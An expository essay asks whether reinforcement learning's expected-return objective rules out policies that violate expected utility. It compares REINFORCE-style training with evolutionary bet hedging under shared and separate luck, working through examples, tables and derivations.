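# Does reinforcement learning's expected-return objective rule out policies that violate expected utility?

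## Expected return, expected utility and shared luck

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The standard objective is to maximise the average score. Natural selection also makes successful behaviour more frequent, by copying the organisms that show it. Yet biologists and economists have found conditions under which it favours behaviour that has a lower average score and violates the usual axioms of rational choice. People train AI systems by reward and also copy them in large numbers. Whether the same thing can happen with these systems depends largely on how luck is distributed among the copies.

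Suppose an agent exists in many copies. In every round, each copy picks one of two actions. The environment rewards the first action in 80 percent of rounds and the second in the other 20 percent, and the copies can't tell in advance which it will be. A copy that picks the rewarded action leaves three copies for the next round, and a copy that picks the other action leaves none. Should every copy take the first action?

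*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* (Zhang, Brennan and Lo, 2014) illustrates this case with weather, where the first action succeeds in sunshine and the second in rain. If each individual has its own weather, no arrangement does better than everyone always choosing the first action, and about four in five members of a large population succeed every round. If everyone has the same weather, the first rainy day kills the whole of a population that always chooses the first action. That day comes in the fifth round on average, and only about 11 percent of such populations survive ten rounds. A population in which 80 percent choose the first action and 20 percent choose the second loses most of its members on a rainy day but never all of them, and in the long run it outgrows populations with any other fixed split.

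Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, apply the model to copies of an AI agent and calculate how much the 80/20 mixture lowers each copy's chance of reward. A copy that follows the mixture earns the reward 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), against 80 percent for a copy that always takes the first action. If all copies face the same luck in half of the rounds and each has its own in the other half, the best share for the first action is 88 percent. The best policy mixes less as the copies share less luck, and it stops mixing only when they share none.

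A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks its actions. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, ending in a score, and the *return* is the total reward the agent collects in it. A policy's *expected return* is its average return over all possible luck. *Selection* is any process that makes some policies more common, or gives them more weight, according to how they score, whether by copying and discarding whole agents or by adjusting the parameters of a single one. A *lineage* is all the copies of one policy over time. A *shared draw* is luck that affects all copies at once, such as the weather (economists call this systematic or aggregate risk), and a *separate draw* is luck that affects each copy independently (idiosyncratic risk).

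Expected return does not depend on whether draws are shared or separate. Always taking the first action earns the reward in 80 percent of cases either way, so its expected return is the same in the world where the lineage flourishes and the world where it dies out.

### What expected utility forbids

Expected utility theory describes an agent by the gambles it would accept. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of those numbers. When the outcomes are returns, the value of a policy is E[u(R)], where R is the return and u is a function that never falls as R rises. *Particle Value Functions* (2017), a paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, explains that every choice of u ranks all policies and that u(R) = R gives expected return. An agent that maximises expected return therefore also maximises expected utility.

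John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 exactly which patterns of choice fit some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states their theorem with four conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles. Its preferences do not run in a circle. However bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. The fourth condition, which critics usually attack, is the independence axiom, under which whatever two gambles have in common does not affect how the agent ranks them. Suppose an agent likes gamble B at least as much as gamble A, and two larger gambles give the same third prize with the same probability but otherwise give A in one case and B in the other. The agent must then like the larger gamble containing B at least as much as the one containing A.

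People often break this rule. In one version of an example by the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize, although both options changed in the same way. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility.

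The most important consequence for selection is that an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a random mixture to the best of the actions mixed. If one action has expected utility 10 and another has 6, choosing between them with a fair coin has expected utility 8, and a biased coin gives another value between 6 and 10. More generally, Adeney (2026) states in *Motivating Mixtures* that, under independence, the value of a mixture always lies between the values of its parts.

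However, an agent that randomises has not necessarily violated the axiom. When two actions have equal expected utility, an expected-utility maximiser can mix them in any proportion without lowering its expected utility. Noise also produces mixing. Adeney ran an experiment in which 900 participants first mixed two lotteries as they liked, then chose between their own mixture and one of the original lotteries. Someone who preferred the mixture should have put all the weight on it the second time. Fewer than 15 percent of observations fitted that pattern, while about 75 percent fitted a noisy preference for one of the two original lotteries.

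Limited memory is another innocent reason for a policy to randomise, and it may be the most common one in reinforcement learning. Imagine a maze with two junctions that look identical to the agent, where the reward requires a left turn at the first and a right turn at the second. A policy without memory that always turns left, or always right, never gets the reward. One that turns left with probability one half at each junction succeeds a quarter of the time, and no policy without memory has a higher expected return. Because it chooses afresh at each junction, it can take a path that neither fixed policy could, so it creates a new gamble rather than a mixture of theirs. *Particle Value Functions* mentions that agents often confuse states in this way when neural networks or similar approximations represent what they know about their situation.

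### Three rules that are easy to confuse

An agent with a curved utility function can depart from expected return and still obey expected utility. *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* (Okasha, 2011) gives the example of a foraging animal choosing between a sure return of 5 and an even chance of 9 or 1. Expected return ranks the two equally. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of return takes the sure 5, because going from 5 to 9 adds less utility than going from 5 to 1 removes. Such an agent will accept a lower average return in exchange for certainty. But it never strictly prefers a coin toss between two actions to the better of them, and it satisfies independence like any other expected-utility maximiser.

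This case causes much confusion because the logarithm also appears in the theory of long-run growth. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, argues that an agent that maximises the growth rate of its wealth violates independence, because its implied utility function changes with the environment, from logarithmic where gains multiply to linear where they add. This is a fair objection to using one utility function for every environment. But within a single environment where gains multiply, the agent ranks one-round gambles by the expected logarithm of its wealth, and that ranking violates none of the expected-utility axioms.

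Some rules do violate expected utility over the agent's own outcomes. One is *probability matching*, which means taking each action as often as it is the rewarded one. Suppose a single agent, with no copies, faces the 80/20 choice. Always taking the likelier action earns the reward 80 percent of the time, and matching earns it 68 percent of the time. Because the only outcomes are reward and no reward, every utility function that values reward more ranks policies by their chance of reward, whatever its curvature. An agent that strictly prefers to match therefore has preferences that no utility function over its own rewards can express. Economists have still built coherent models of such agents. *Deliberately Stochastic*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger, Ortoleva and colleagues, models a person who randomises on purpose because the mixture is the best available lottery by that person's own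 preferences.

Another such rule ranks gambles by a quantile of the return, such as the median. Under the median rule, a 60 percent chance of 10 ranks above a sure 5, since the medians are 10 and 5. Suppose the episode first has a 40 percent chance of ending with a return of zero, whichever option the agent picks. The chance of 10 falls to 36 percent, so the first option's median drops to 0, while the second option still has a 60 percent chance of 5 and a median of 5. Adding the same chance of zero to both options has reversed their ranking, which violates independence. But the median of a mixture never exceeds the larger of the two medians, so a test that checks only for a preference for mixing would not detect the violation.

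The lineage in the opening case combines features of both kinds of rule. Each copy that matches makes a choice that no expected-utility maximiser would make given that copy's own prospects, but the lineage as a whole maximises the expected logarithm of its size, which is an ordinary curved utility. Both descriptions can hold because the lineage divides its copies between the two options instead of gambling all of them on one. Sending 80 percent of the copies one way and 20 percent the other multiplies the lineage by 2.4 on a sunny day and by 0.6 on a rainy one. No coin toss between "all to the first" and "all to the second" could produce that outcome. The logarithm has to apply to the size of the lineage. If it applied to the number of offspring of one copy, every available choice would score minus infinity, since each carries some chance of leaving none.

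The best choice for an individual can differ from the best choice for its lineage even when copies do not randomise. Okasha retells an example from the economist Arthur Robson. In lottery A, one coin toss decides whether everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1. In lottery B, each individual has its own coin toss, for 8.5 offspring or 1. Any single individual should prefer A, which is as good as B on one side of the coin and better on the other. A also has the higher expected return, 5 against 4.75. But a lineage that takes B grows by a steady factor of 4.75 per round, while one that takes A grows by a factor of only about 3 in the long run, as the next section derives, so selection favours B. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, concluded that a random environment selects a criterion for choosing among gambles that does not satisfy the expected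 utility theorem.

Whether the growth-maximising rule violates expected utility depends on how its outcomes are described. Heller and Nehama summarise two standard ways of representing the rule. An agent can apply a logarithmic utility to shared risk and a linear one to separate risk, or it can maximise its expected relative success, meaning its offspring divided by the population average. Under the second description, the rule is linear in probabilities and obeys expected utility. Okasha accepts the mathematics but doubts that evolution could often produce an organism that maximises relative success, because tracking everyone else's success is hard and probably impossible for most organisms. For AI systems, the natural outcome is the agent's own return. A *non-expected-utility policy* is therefore one whose choices among gambles over its own return fit no utility function, even if a utility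 function over its share of a population would fit them.

### The claim and the usual argument for it

This section examines the claim that reinforcement learning cannot select for a policy that violates expected utility, because it maximises expected return. The usual argument is that training consists of a very large number of episodes, each with its own luck, so good and bad luck average out and training adjusts the policy roughly according to its expected return. Expected return is expected utility with a linear utility function. On this argument, a policy that mixes a better action with a worse one scores lower than a policy that always takes the better one, so training removes the mixing.

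Versions of this argument appear in the evolutionary literature as a contrast to the case of common weather. Brennan and colleagues note that if each copy met its own state, a lineage with a share f of its copies taking the first action would grow each round by a factor proportional to 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f). This factor rises with f, so f = 1 is best and matching loses its advantage. Brennan and Lo (2009), in *The Origin of Behavior*, make the more general point that under separate risk, the same behavior is best for the individual and the population.

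The arithmetic is sound, but the step from the objective to the process is doubtful. An objective is a formula, and the training procedure, along with how people later choose and copy what it produces, may not follow it. The argument holds only if the episodes that determine whether a policy is kept have separate luck and their returns enter as a plain average. The most common training algorithms, called policy gradients, do follow expected return, for reasons covered in the section on the basic training loop. Brennan and colleagues point to looser forms of selection already in use: a training loop that runs many instances of a model and carries forward those that earned a reward, a customer who gives the next job to the instance that finished the last one, and a platform that cuts off an instance for breaking a rule. How much luck the instances share in such settings is an empirical question.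 Brennan and colleagues treat a customer's private judgment of one instance as separate luck, which they say gives no reason to hedge. Their experiments use small neural networks, and they do not claim to have established that the same mechanisms govern deployed language models.

The claim is about behaviour. As Brennan and colleagues stress, selection acts only on what an agent does. A process that favours an 80/20 split will favour it whether the split comes from a deliberate calculation, a random number generator or two groups of copies, each with its own fixed action. A policy that always takes the better action also need not contain anything like a utility function. Okasha reports that orthodox expected utility theorists use utility to represent an agent's choices, not to explain them. Evidence that a procedure selects for expected return would therefore not show what happens inside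 the network it produces. Nor could we tell which behaviour the procedure had favoured by finding a utility-like quantity inside a network.

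## How shared luck changes which behaviour spreads

The 80/20 mixture wins because each round multiplies a lineage's size by some factor, and a single factor of zero cancels all earlier growth. Brennan and Lo built a model around this fact. Individuals live for one round, choose once between two actions, leave a number of offspring that depends on the result, and die. Offspring inherit their parent's probability f of taking the first action.

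### The 80/20 case, step by step

Suppose a copy that takes the rewarded action leaves m copies, and a copy that takes the other action leaves none. In a large lineage, a share f of the copies takes the first action. If the environment rewards that action, the lineage grows by the factor mf. If it rewards the second action, the lineage grows by m(1 − f). After T rounds, k of which rewarded the first action, the lineage has multiplied by

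m^T × f^k × (1 − f)^(T − k).

The order of the rounds makes no difference. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by T gives the average logarithmic growth per round. Over many rounds the fraction k/T settles at 0.8, so this average approaches

g(f) = log m + 0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f).

This is the lineage's *growth rate*, the expected logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies in one round. Its slope is 0.8/f − 0.2/(1 − f), which is zero when 0.8(1 − f) = 0.2f, that is, when f = 0.8. The slope falls as f rises, so this is the only maximum. The number m adds the same amount to every policy's growth rate, so it doesn't affect which policy is best.

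At f = 1 the last term is minus infinity, which represents extinction. A lineage that always takes the first action survives t rounds with probability 0.8^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The table uses m = 3, as in the opening case.

| Share taking the first action | Factor when it earns the reward | Factor when it does not | Average factor | Long-run factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
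| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 80% | 2.40 | 0.60 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 2.70 | 0.30 | 2.22 | 1.74 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 0.03 | 2.38 | 1.18 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0 | 2.40 | extinct |

The best policy differs between the last two columns. The average factor rises with f, so a lineage that always takes the first action has the largest expected size at every date. After ten rounds it has about 59,000 descendants per founding copy in 11 percent of histories and none in the rest, for an average of about 6,300. The matching lineage averages only about 1,250, with a median of about 400. A procedure that averaged over all possible histories would therefore choose always taking the first action. But natural selection happens in only one history, and if that history is long enough, the matching lineage is almost certain to be larger, even though its copies earn the reward only 68 percent of the time.

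Brennan and colleagues show that a lineage with any other mixture grows more slowly than the matching lineage, by an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment's reward frequencies and the lineage's shares. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A lineage that sends 90 percent of its copies to the first action loses 0.044 per round in logarithmic growth, so after 100 rounds it is about 1 percent as large as the matching lineage. One that sends 81 percent loses only about 0.0003 per round and takes some 3,000 rounds to fall to 37 percent of the matching lineage's size. Selection therefore removes lineages that almost always choose one action fairly quickly, but it settles the exact proportion very slowly.

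In a short history, the result can easily go the other way. Until the first bad round, the lineage that always takes the first action gains 25 percent on the matching lineage every round. In about a third of histories, the first five rounds include no bad one, and the first-action lineage is then three times as large as the matching lineage. If selection stopped after three rounds, the first-action lineage would be ahead slightly more often than not.

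The derivation also depends on there being many copies. Brennan and colleagues assume a continuum of them, so exactly a share f takes the first action. If a lineage has only four copies, and each independently takes the first action with probability 0.8, all four take it 41 percent of the time. When they do, a bad round kills the whole lineage even though its policy is mixed.

### When hedging means mixing

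Biologists call this kind of protection *bet hedging*. For example, a plant's seeds can germinate this year or wait for a better one, an example Okasha also mentions. If all the seeds germinate in a drought year, the line ends. Dormant seeds contribute nothing in a good year, but they let the line continue after a bad one. Brennan and Lo trace their result to earlier biological work, including William Cooper and Robert Kaplan's 1982 paper on "adaptive coin-flipping". Cooper and Kaplan regarded such behaviour as a form of altruism, since individuals seem to give up some of their own reproductive success for the population.

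However, shared luck often favours caution over mixing. In another example from Brennan and Lo, one option always gives 3 offspring, and the other gives everyone who takes it either 2 or 4 with equal chance. Both average 3, but one good and one bad round of the risky option multiply the lineage by 8, while two rounds of the safe option multiply it by 9. The lineage therefore grows fastest if every member takes the safe option. An expected-utility maximiser with logarithmic utility would also take it, so violating the theory brings no advantage in this example.

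When every copy in a lineage takes action a, moving a few copies to action b raises the growth rate if the ratio of b's offspring to a's, averaged over the states of the shared luck, exceeds 1. This is because the lineage's proportional gain or loss in each state depends on that ratio. Brennan and Lo prove that a mixture is best when the average ratio exceeds 1 in both directions, b to a and a to b. In the example of 2 or 4 against a sure 3, the ratio of risky to safe is 2/3 or 4/3, which averages exactly 1, so a lineage that plays safe would not grow faster by moving copies to the risky action. In the 80/20 case, the ratio of the second action's offspring to the first's is infinite in a fifth of rounds, so the average exceeds 1 and mixing is best.

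### Partly shared luck

Brennan and colleagues relax the assumption of common luck by letting all copies share one draw in a fraction κ of rounds and giving each copy its own draw in the others. In a round with separate draws, a large lineage always grows by the factor m[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)]. The growth rate becomes

log m + κ[0.8 log f + 0.2 log(1 − f)] + (1 − κ) log[0.8f + 0.2(1 − f)].

The best proportion for the first action is 0.88 when the copies share half of the draws (κ = 1/2) and 0.97 when they share one in ten (κ = 1/10). Keeping to the 80/20 mixture therefore gives lower logarithmic growth than the best mixture, by 0.021 per round at κ = 1/2 and 0.103 at κ = 1/10. But a lineage that always takes the first action still dies out for any κ above zero. At κ = 1/10, it lasts no more than 50 rounds on average.

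The conclusion that a little sharing always leaves a little mixing depends on how this model represents sharing. When copies share a draw, they share it completely, and every copy that chose wrongly disappears. Milder common luck can leave no reason to mix at all. Suppose the first action has a 90 percent chance of reward in four rounds out of five and a 40 percent chance in the fifth. The second action is rewarded whenever the first is not, and each copy's result is drawn separately given that round's chances. The first action still earns the reward 80 percent of the time overall, and the copies' results still tend to move together. The ratio of the second action's chance of reward to the first's is 1/9 in good rounds and 1.5 in bad ones, which averages 0.39. Because this average is below 1, every copy should take the first action, even though the second is better in bad rounds. Finding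 that copies succeed and fail together is therefore not enough to show that selection favours mixing.

### Mistakes that are not fatal

In the other relaxation, Brennan and colleagues suppose that a copy that wrongly takes the first action still leaves a fraction η of the normal number of offspring, while one that wrongly takes the second still leaves none. The best share for the first action is then 0.8/(1 − η), up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.1, the best share is 0.889. When η is 0.2 or more, it is 1, so every copy should take the first action even though all copies share every draw.

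The ratio test explains the threshold. When η is 20 percent, the second action leaves five times as many copies as the first in the bad rounds and none in the good ones. The average ratio is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so moving copies away from the first action gains nothing. If wrong choices of either action leave the same fraction, the paper's general formula gives a best share of 0.867 at 10 percent survival, and mixing stops at 25 percent. A process that halves the losing copies in each round would therefore favour the policy with the highest expected return in this example, even with fully shared luck.

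Brennan and colleagues study the two relaxations separately, but they reinforce each other. If copies share half of their draws, mixing stops once about 11 percent of those that wrongly took the first action survive. If they share one draw in ten, a survival rate of less than 3 percent is enough to stop it. Mixing therefore requires shared luck that occasionally reverses the ranking of the actions and nearly wipes out the copies that chose wrongly. In nature, a drought can do this. Whether a procedure for training or choosing AI systems meets this condition depends on how harshly it treats a bad result, which varies greatly between procedures.

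### Why selection treats two identical gambles differently

In 1996, Robson asked more generally which attitude to risk selection will favour. In a fixed environment, the successful type maximises its expected number of offspring, so its choices among gambles over goods follow ordinary expected utility. In a random environment, the successful type is strictly less averse to risks that individuals face independently than to risks that everyone shares.

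In a derivation by Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, each member of a lineage leaves x or y offspring with equal chance. If the draws are separate, about half of a large lineage leaves x and the rest leaves y in every round, so the lineage grows by the arithmetic mean, (x + y)/2. If the draw is shared, the whole lineage multiplies by x in about half of the rounds and by y in the rest, so its long-run growth factor per round is the geometric mean, √(xy), which is smaller whenever x and y differ. Robson's lottery A, the shared toss for 9 offspring or 1, therefore has a long-run growth factor of √9 = 3, so it is outgrown by lottery B, whose private tosses give a growth factor of 4.75.

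Expected utility cannot account for this pattern, because it evaluates a gamble only by the probabilities of the agent's own outcomes. A shared toss for 9 or 1 offspring and a private toss for 9 or 1 have the same probabilities, so every utility function over one's own offspring ranks them equally. Selection favours the private toss, which has a growth factor of 5, compared with 3 for the shared toss. It even favours B over A, although A *first-order stochastically dominates* B, meaning that every agent whose utility rises with its number of offspring prefers A. Robson writes in the abstract that the selected criterion may lead to the choice of a dominated gamble.

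A copy that mixes its actions violates the independence axiom because it strictly prefers the 80/20 mixture to either action alone. Under that axiom, the value of a mixture lies between the values of its parts.

Robson and Robalino also recount an objection by Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes, who replaced separate generations with continuous reproduction. In their model, shared luck switches a lineage's growth rate between two values. Over a long period, each value applies about half the time, so the lineage grows exactly as fast as one that always has the average rate, and the penalty for shared risk disappears. The penalty comes from the curvature of the logarithm, which is almost a straight line for small changes. If each shared draw makes a lineage 10 percent larger or smaller, with equal chance, the lineage loses about 0.5 percent per round relative to steady average growth. With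 changes of 1 percent, it loses about 0.005 percent.

Robson and Larry Samuelson replied in 2019 that real organisms do not start reproducing at birth. Once fertility or mortality depends on age, shared and separate risk generally have different effects again, and types that face separate risk usually do better. A delay before reproduction works much like a separate generation, because luck can build up before the next round of copying. The interval between rounds of copying therefore matters as much as whether risk is shared.

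People seem to treat shared risk differently. In an experiment by Ryan Oprea and Robalino, each subject stacked between 0 and 50 boxes before a laser fired at a random height. The subject earned money for each box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes, but subjects playing alone stacked 19.5 on average. They stacked slightly fewer when the same laser decided the earnings of 30 other people, even in a version where their choice did not affect the others. This extra caution was about as large as the difference in risk aversion between men and women, and it disappeared when the subject's luck was the opposite of the group's. The result agrees with Robson's prediction, but a small effect among 31 people in a laboratory cannot establish that natural selection produced it.

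### Can expected-utility maximisers do as well?

The argument so far relies on inferring the preferences of a lineage's members from the lineage's growth. That inference is open to dispute, because a population can split between two options even if none of its members wants to randomise.

Sinn (2003), in *Weber's Law and the Biological Evolution of Risk Preferences*, argues that selection favours expected utility, and offers a proof that a population of expected-utility maximisers with logarithmic utility will almost certainly outgrow a population with any other preference. Heller and Nehama (2023), in *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, agree that logarithmic utility is best if all members of a population have the same preference and therefore choose alike. They then examine what happens if members have different preferences.

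Members of a population each choose between a sure 2 offspring and a shared gamble that gives everyone who takes it either 1 or 5, with equal chance. If all take the sure option, the population doubles each round. If all take the gamble, it grows in the long run by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, per round. It grows fastest, by a factor of about 2.31, when two thirds take the gamble and the rest take the sure option. Agents with identical utility functions will not split this way unless they are indifferent between the two options.

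Heller and Nehama give each agent a utility function from a standard family with one parameter, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, and spread the coefficients evenly between 0 and 2. At 0 the agent values a gamble at its arithmetic mean, at 1 at its geometric mean, and at 2 at its harmonic mean, which is lower still. In the example, agents with a coefficient below about 1.35 take the gamble. They make up 67.5 percent of the population, very close to the ideal two thirds. Every agent maximises its own expected utility and none randomises.

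Heller and Nehama simulated 10.7 million choices between a safe option and a risky one under shared luck, with the odds and payoffs changing from one round to the next. A population of expected-utility maximisers with evenly spread risk aversion grew only 0.14 percent more slowly per round than the theoretical optimum. The shortfall was 2.1 percent when everyone had logarithmic utility, and 7.7 percent when everyone maximised the expected number of offspring, the equivalent of expected return here.

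The remaining 0.14 percent belongs to violators. Heller and Nehama show that in the exactly optimal population of this kind, the agent with the median degree of risk aversion breaks independence. This agent prefers a sure 3 to a gamble that pays 1.5 with probability 3/4 and 20 otherwise. But when a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or a third lottery, which pays 10 or 15, the agent prefers the gamble to the sure 3, although the chance of getting the third lottery is the same either way.

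An advantage of 0.14 percent compounds, but one lineage would need about 500 rounds to become twice as large as another. Heller and Nehama suggest that the burden of the extra brainpower needed for complicated preferences would outweigh their benefit to an organism, though they admit they have no formal model of that burden.

Their answer covers a choice between one safe and one risky option, but the 80/20 case has no safe option. Every expected-utility maximiser that values reward takes the first action there, however risk-averse it is. Even if the copies differed in risk aversion, they would all take that action, and the lineage would die in the first bad round. A fifth of the copies would need some other reason to take the second action, such as a different belief about the odds.

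The answer also requires lasting differences between the copies. Heller and Nehama imagine one genotype that produces different temperaments in different individuals. They note that each agent could instead draw a temperament at random for every decision. That would produce the same growth, but no single utility function would then fit all of one agent's choices. Identical copies of a program would have to vary in this second way, unless their individual circumstances gave them lasting differences.

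Shared luck can therefore select against maximising expected return without selecting for violations of expected utility. It clearly favours copies that violate expected utility over their own returns in cases like the 80/20 choice, where no degree of caution will make a copy take the less likely action. Where a safe alternative exists, a varied population of utility maximisers can do almost as well as the violators.

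### Five questions for any selection process

Anyone who wants to apply this theory to a particular stage of training or deployment needs to know five things about it.

1. What does the process copy or drop? A result matters for selection only if it changes how common a policy is. If a customer dismisses one instance of a model but the developer goes on supplying the same model to everyone else, the dismissal has removed a copy without making the policy any less available. The unit may be a single action, a set of parameters or a whole model family, and the answers to the other questions may differ for each.

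2. Which luck do copies of the same policy share? Separate luck averages out within a large lineage and leaves the policy with the highest expected return ahead. For mixing to pay, shared luck must sometimes reverse which action is better, and by a wide enough margin to pass the ratio test. A common source of noise that raises or lowers all scores together does not do this.

3. Do results enter linearly? In a *linear update*, each episode's return counts in proportion, unaffected by how other episodes turned out. Suppose someone adds up each policy's average score per copy over 100 rounds and keeps the policy with the highest total. Always taking the first action then beats matching by about 80 to 68, even if every copy shares every draw, because a bad round subtracts from a sum and does not wipe it out. The opposite extreme is *truncation selection*, which copies the top scorers and discards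 the bottom ones, whatever the margins. Here even separate luck can favour a lower average: a policy that scores 6 in 60 percent of episodes and 0 in the rest averages 3.6, yet it beats a policy that always scores 5 in most single comparisons.

4. How often does the luck change, and over how many rounds of copying? If it changes many times before each round of copying, it averages out first. If it never changes, the winner is whichever policy suits the one draw that occurred, and a mixture has no advantage. Hedging pays when the luck changes between rounds of copying and there are enough rounds for a bad draw to arrive.

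5. Can an option disappear for good? The 80/20 result depends on a wrong choice leaving no copies or very few. A process that keeps a reasonable fraction of the losers removes most of the reason to hedge. So does one that can bring back a discarded policy in sufficient numbers, from mutation or a saved copy. Without such a source, Brennan and Lo point out, a behaviour that has vanished cannot return even if the environment changes and it becomes the best one.

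## Checking the basic training loop

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, changes the policy's parameters to make the actions taken in high-scoring episodes more probable, then discards the batch and runs a new one. All the episodes in a batch use the same parameters, so a bad episode only contributes a term to the next adjustment. It doesn't remove a policy the way a drought removes a line of plants.

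### The update and its average

Let θ stand for the parameters and p(τ) for the probability that the policy with these parameters produces a particular episode τ, whose return is R(τ). The expected return is a sum over all possible episodes:

J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ).

The gradient ∇J is the direction in which a small change in θ raises J fastest. Only p(τ) depends on θ, so ∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ). No computer can go through every possible episode, but because ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), the same sum is an average over episodes that the policy itself produces:

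∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ) = E[R(τ) ∇log p(τ)].

The algorithm can therefore run one episode, multiply its return by ∇log p(τ), and obtain an estimate of ∇J that is correct on average. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for everything else. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. The algorithm therefore needs only the policy's action probabilities and the return.

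*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) applies this derivation to language models. A typical procedure samples several answers to a question, gives each answer a weight, and moves the parameters along the average of the weighted ∇log p terms. In plain REINFORCE, a correct answer has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0. In expectation, the update then follows the gradient of the expected return, which here is the probability of a correct answer averaged over the questions.

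The derivation does not require the luck in one episode of a batch to be independent of the luck in another. The update is the mean of n terms, and the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent. Davis and Recht do not consider episodes that share luck, but this rule is enough to extend the derivation to them, provided each episode, taken by itself, has the right distribution: each kind of luck comes up as often as it does in the environment, and the current policy picks the actions. Their proof does use independence where the weight on one answer depends on how the other answers scored, as in methods that normalise scores within a group.

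The 80/20 choice illustrates this. Suppose the policy has a single parameter z, the log-odds of taking the first action, and f is the resulting probability of taking it. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − f for the first action and −f for the second. If all episodes in a large batch share a draw that rewards the first action, a fraction f of them earn a reward and each contributes 1 − f, so the update is f(1 − f). If the shared draw rewards the second action, the update is −f(1 − f). The average over draws is (0.8 − 0.2) f(1 − f), or 0.6 f(1 − f). If every episode has its own draw, each large batch gives almost exactly this value. The average update is positive at every f between 0 and 1, including 0.8, so training does not settle at the matching mixture in either case.

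The usual argument for reinforcement learning therefore relies on the wrong condition. The average update follows expected return because the update is linear in the returns. This would hold even if chance affected all the episodes in each batch in the same way.

### What shared luck does change

Shared luck makes each update noisier. Suppose that each of n returns has variance s² and that any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)ρs², and dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

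s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With separate draws, the correlation ρ is 0 and the variance of the mean return shrinks to s²/n, but when episodes share draws, it never falls below ρs², however large the batch. A policy that always takes the first action in the 80/20 case has s² = 0.16. In a batch of 64 episodes with separate draws, the mean return has a standard deviation of 0.05. If all 64 share a draw, the standard deviation is 0.4, the same as for a single episode. With a correlation of 0.1, the 64 episodes are about as informative as nine independent ones, and no batch, however large, is as informative as eleven.

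The same formula applies to any one component of the update, using that component's own variance and correlation, which can differ from those of the returns. For example, when the policy takes each action half the time, every episode has a 50 percent chance of reward whichever action the shared draw rewards, so the returns of two episodes are uncorrelated. But their contributions to the update have a correlation of about 0.39, because the shared draw determines which action those contributions favour, and checking only the returns for correlation would miss this.

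Noise of this kind averages out over successive batches under two further conditions: the luck must change often, and the steps must be small. The result about the average covers a single update from given parameters, and the next update starts from different ones. With small steps, the parameters hardly change over a hundred batches, so a hundred updates add up to roughly a hundred times the gradient of expected return. With large steps, or with luck that lasts for most of a run, the policy can settle on one action before the noise averages out. The next section covers this case.

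The linearity must also extend all the way from the returns to the parameters. Many training programs use gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, and a cap applied after the batch has been averaged makes shared luck matter again. Suppose one action always returns 0, while another returns 1 in 80 percent of rounds and −9 in the rest, for an average of −1. The policy starts by taking each action half the time. With separate draws, the second action's returns in a large batch average about −1, so the update moves the policy away from that action, with or without a cap. With a shared draw, suppose the cap leaves the first good-round update unchanged but cuts a bad-round update to the same size. Good rounds are four times as common, so the policy moves towards the worse action.

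As the policy becomes more certain, all its updates shrink and the cap has less effect. With small steps, this policy settles at choosing the worse action about 93 percent of the time and the better one about 7 percent. Shared luck and a cap can therefore together produce a lasting mixture of a better and a worse action, although neither would do so alone. This is a constructed case with one decision and one parameter. In practice, a batch often covers many tasks whose luck is at least partly separate, and the cap applies to their combined update. Still, anyone who relies on the linearity argument should check for such caps.

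### Adding returns and multiplying copies

A second hypothetical example, calculated rather than measured in an experiment, distinguishes training from natural selection more clearly. A safe action always yields 1. A risky action yields 1.7 or 0.5, depending on a fair coin toss shared by everyone in each round. The risky action's average yield is 1.1, but its geometric mean is √(1.7 × 0.5), or about 0.92.

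In the first process, each action has its own population of copies, which is multiplied by the action's yield. The ratio of risky to safe copies is then multiplied by 1.7 or 0.5, which adds the *logarithm* of the yield to the log-odds of the risky action. In the second process, a training rule adds the yield itself, times a step size of 0.1, to each action's score in the log-odds. The table shows both processes starting from equal shares.

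| Process | Change in log-odds after a good toss | Change after a bad toss | Average change | Risky share after 50 good and 50 bad tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying in proportion to yield | +0.53 | −0.69 | −0.08 | 0.03% |
| Adding returns to log-odds | +0.07 | −0.05 | +0.01 | 73% |

With the same tosses and yields, copying favours the safe action, while adding favours the risky one. REINFORCE behaves like the adding process. In a large batch, its update to the log-odds is the difference between the two yields multiplied by f(1 − f), where f is now the probability of the risky action. That factor makes the update smaller but does not change its direction.

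A lineage that sends two sevenths of its copies to the risky action in every round outgrows both the all-safe and the all-risky lineage. Its size is multiplied by 1.2 after a good toss and by 0.857 after a bad one, for a long-run growth factor of about 1.014 per round. A training rule that adds returns would remove this mixture, because the average return keeps rising as the share of the risky action rises.

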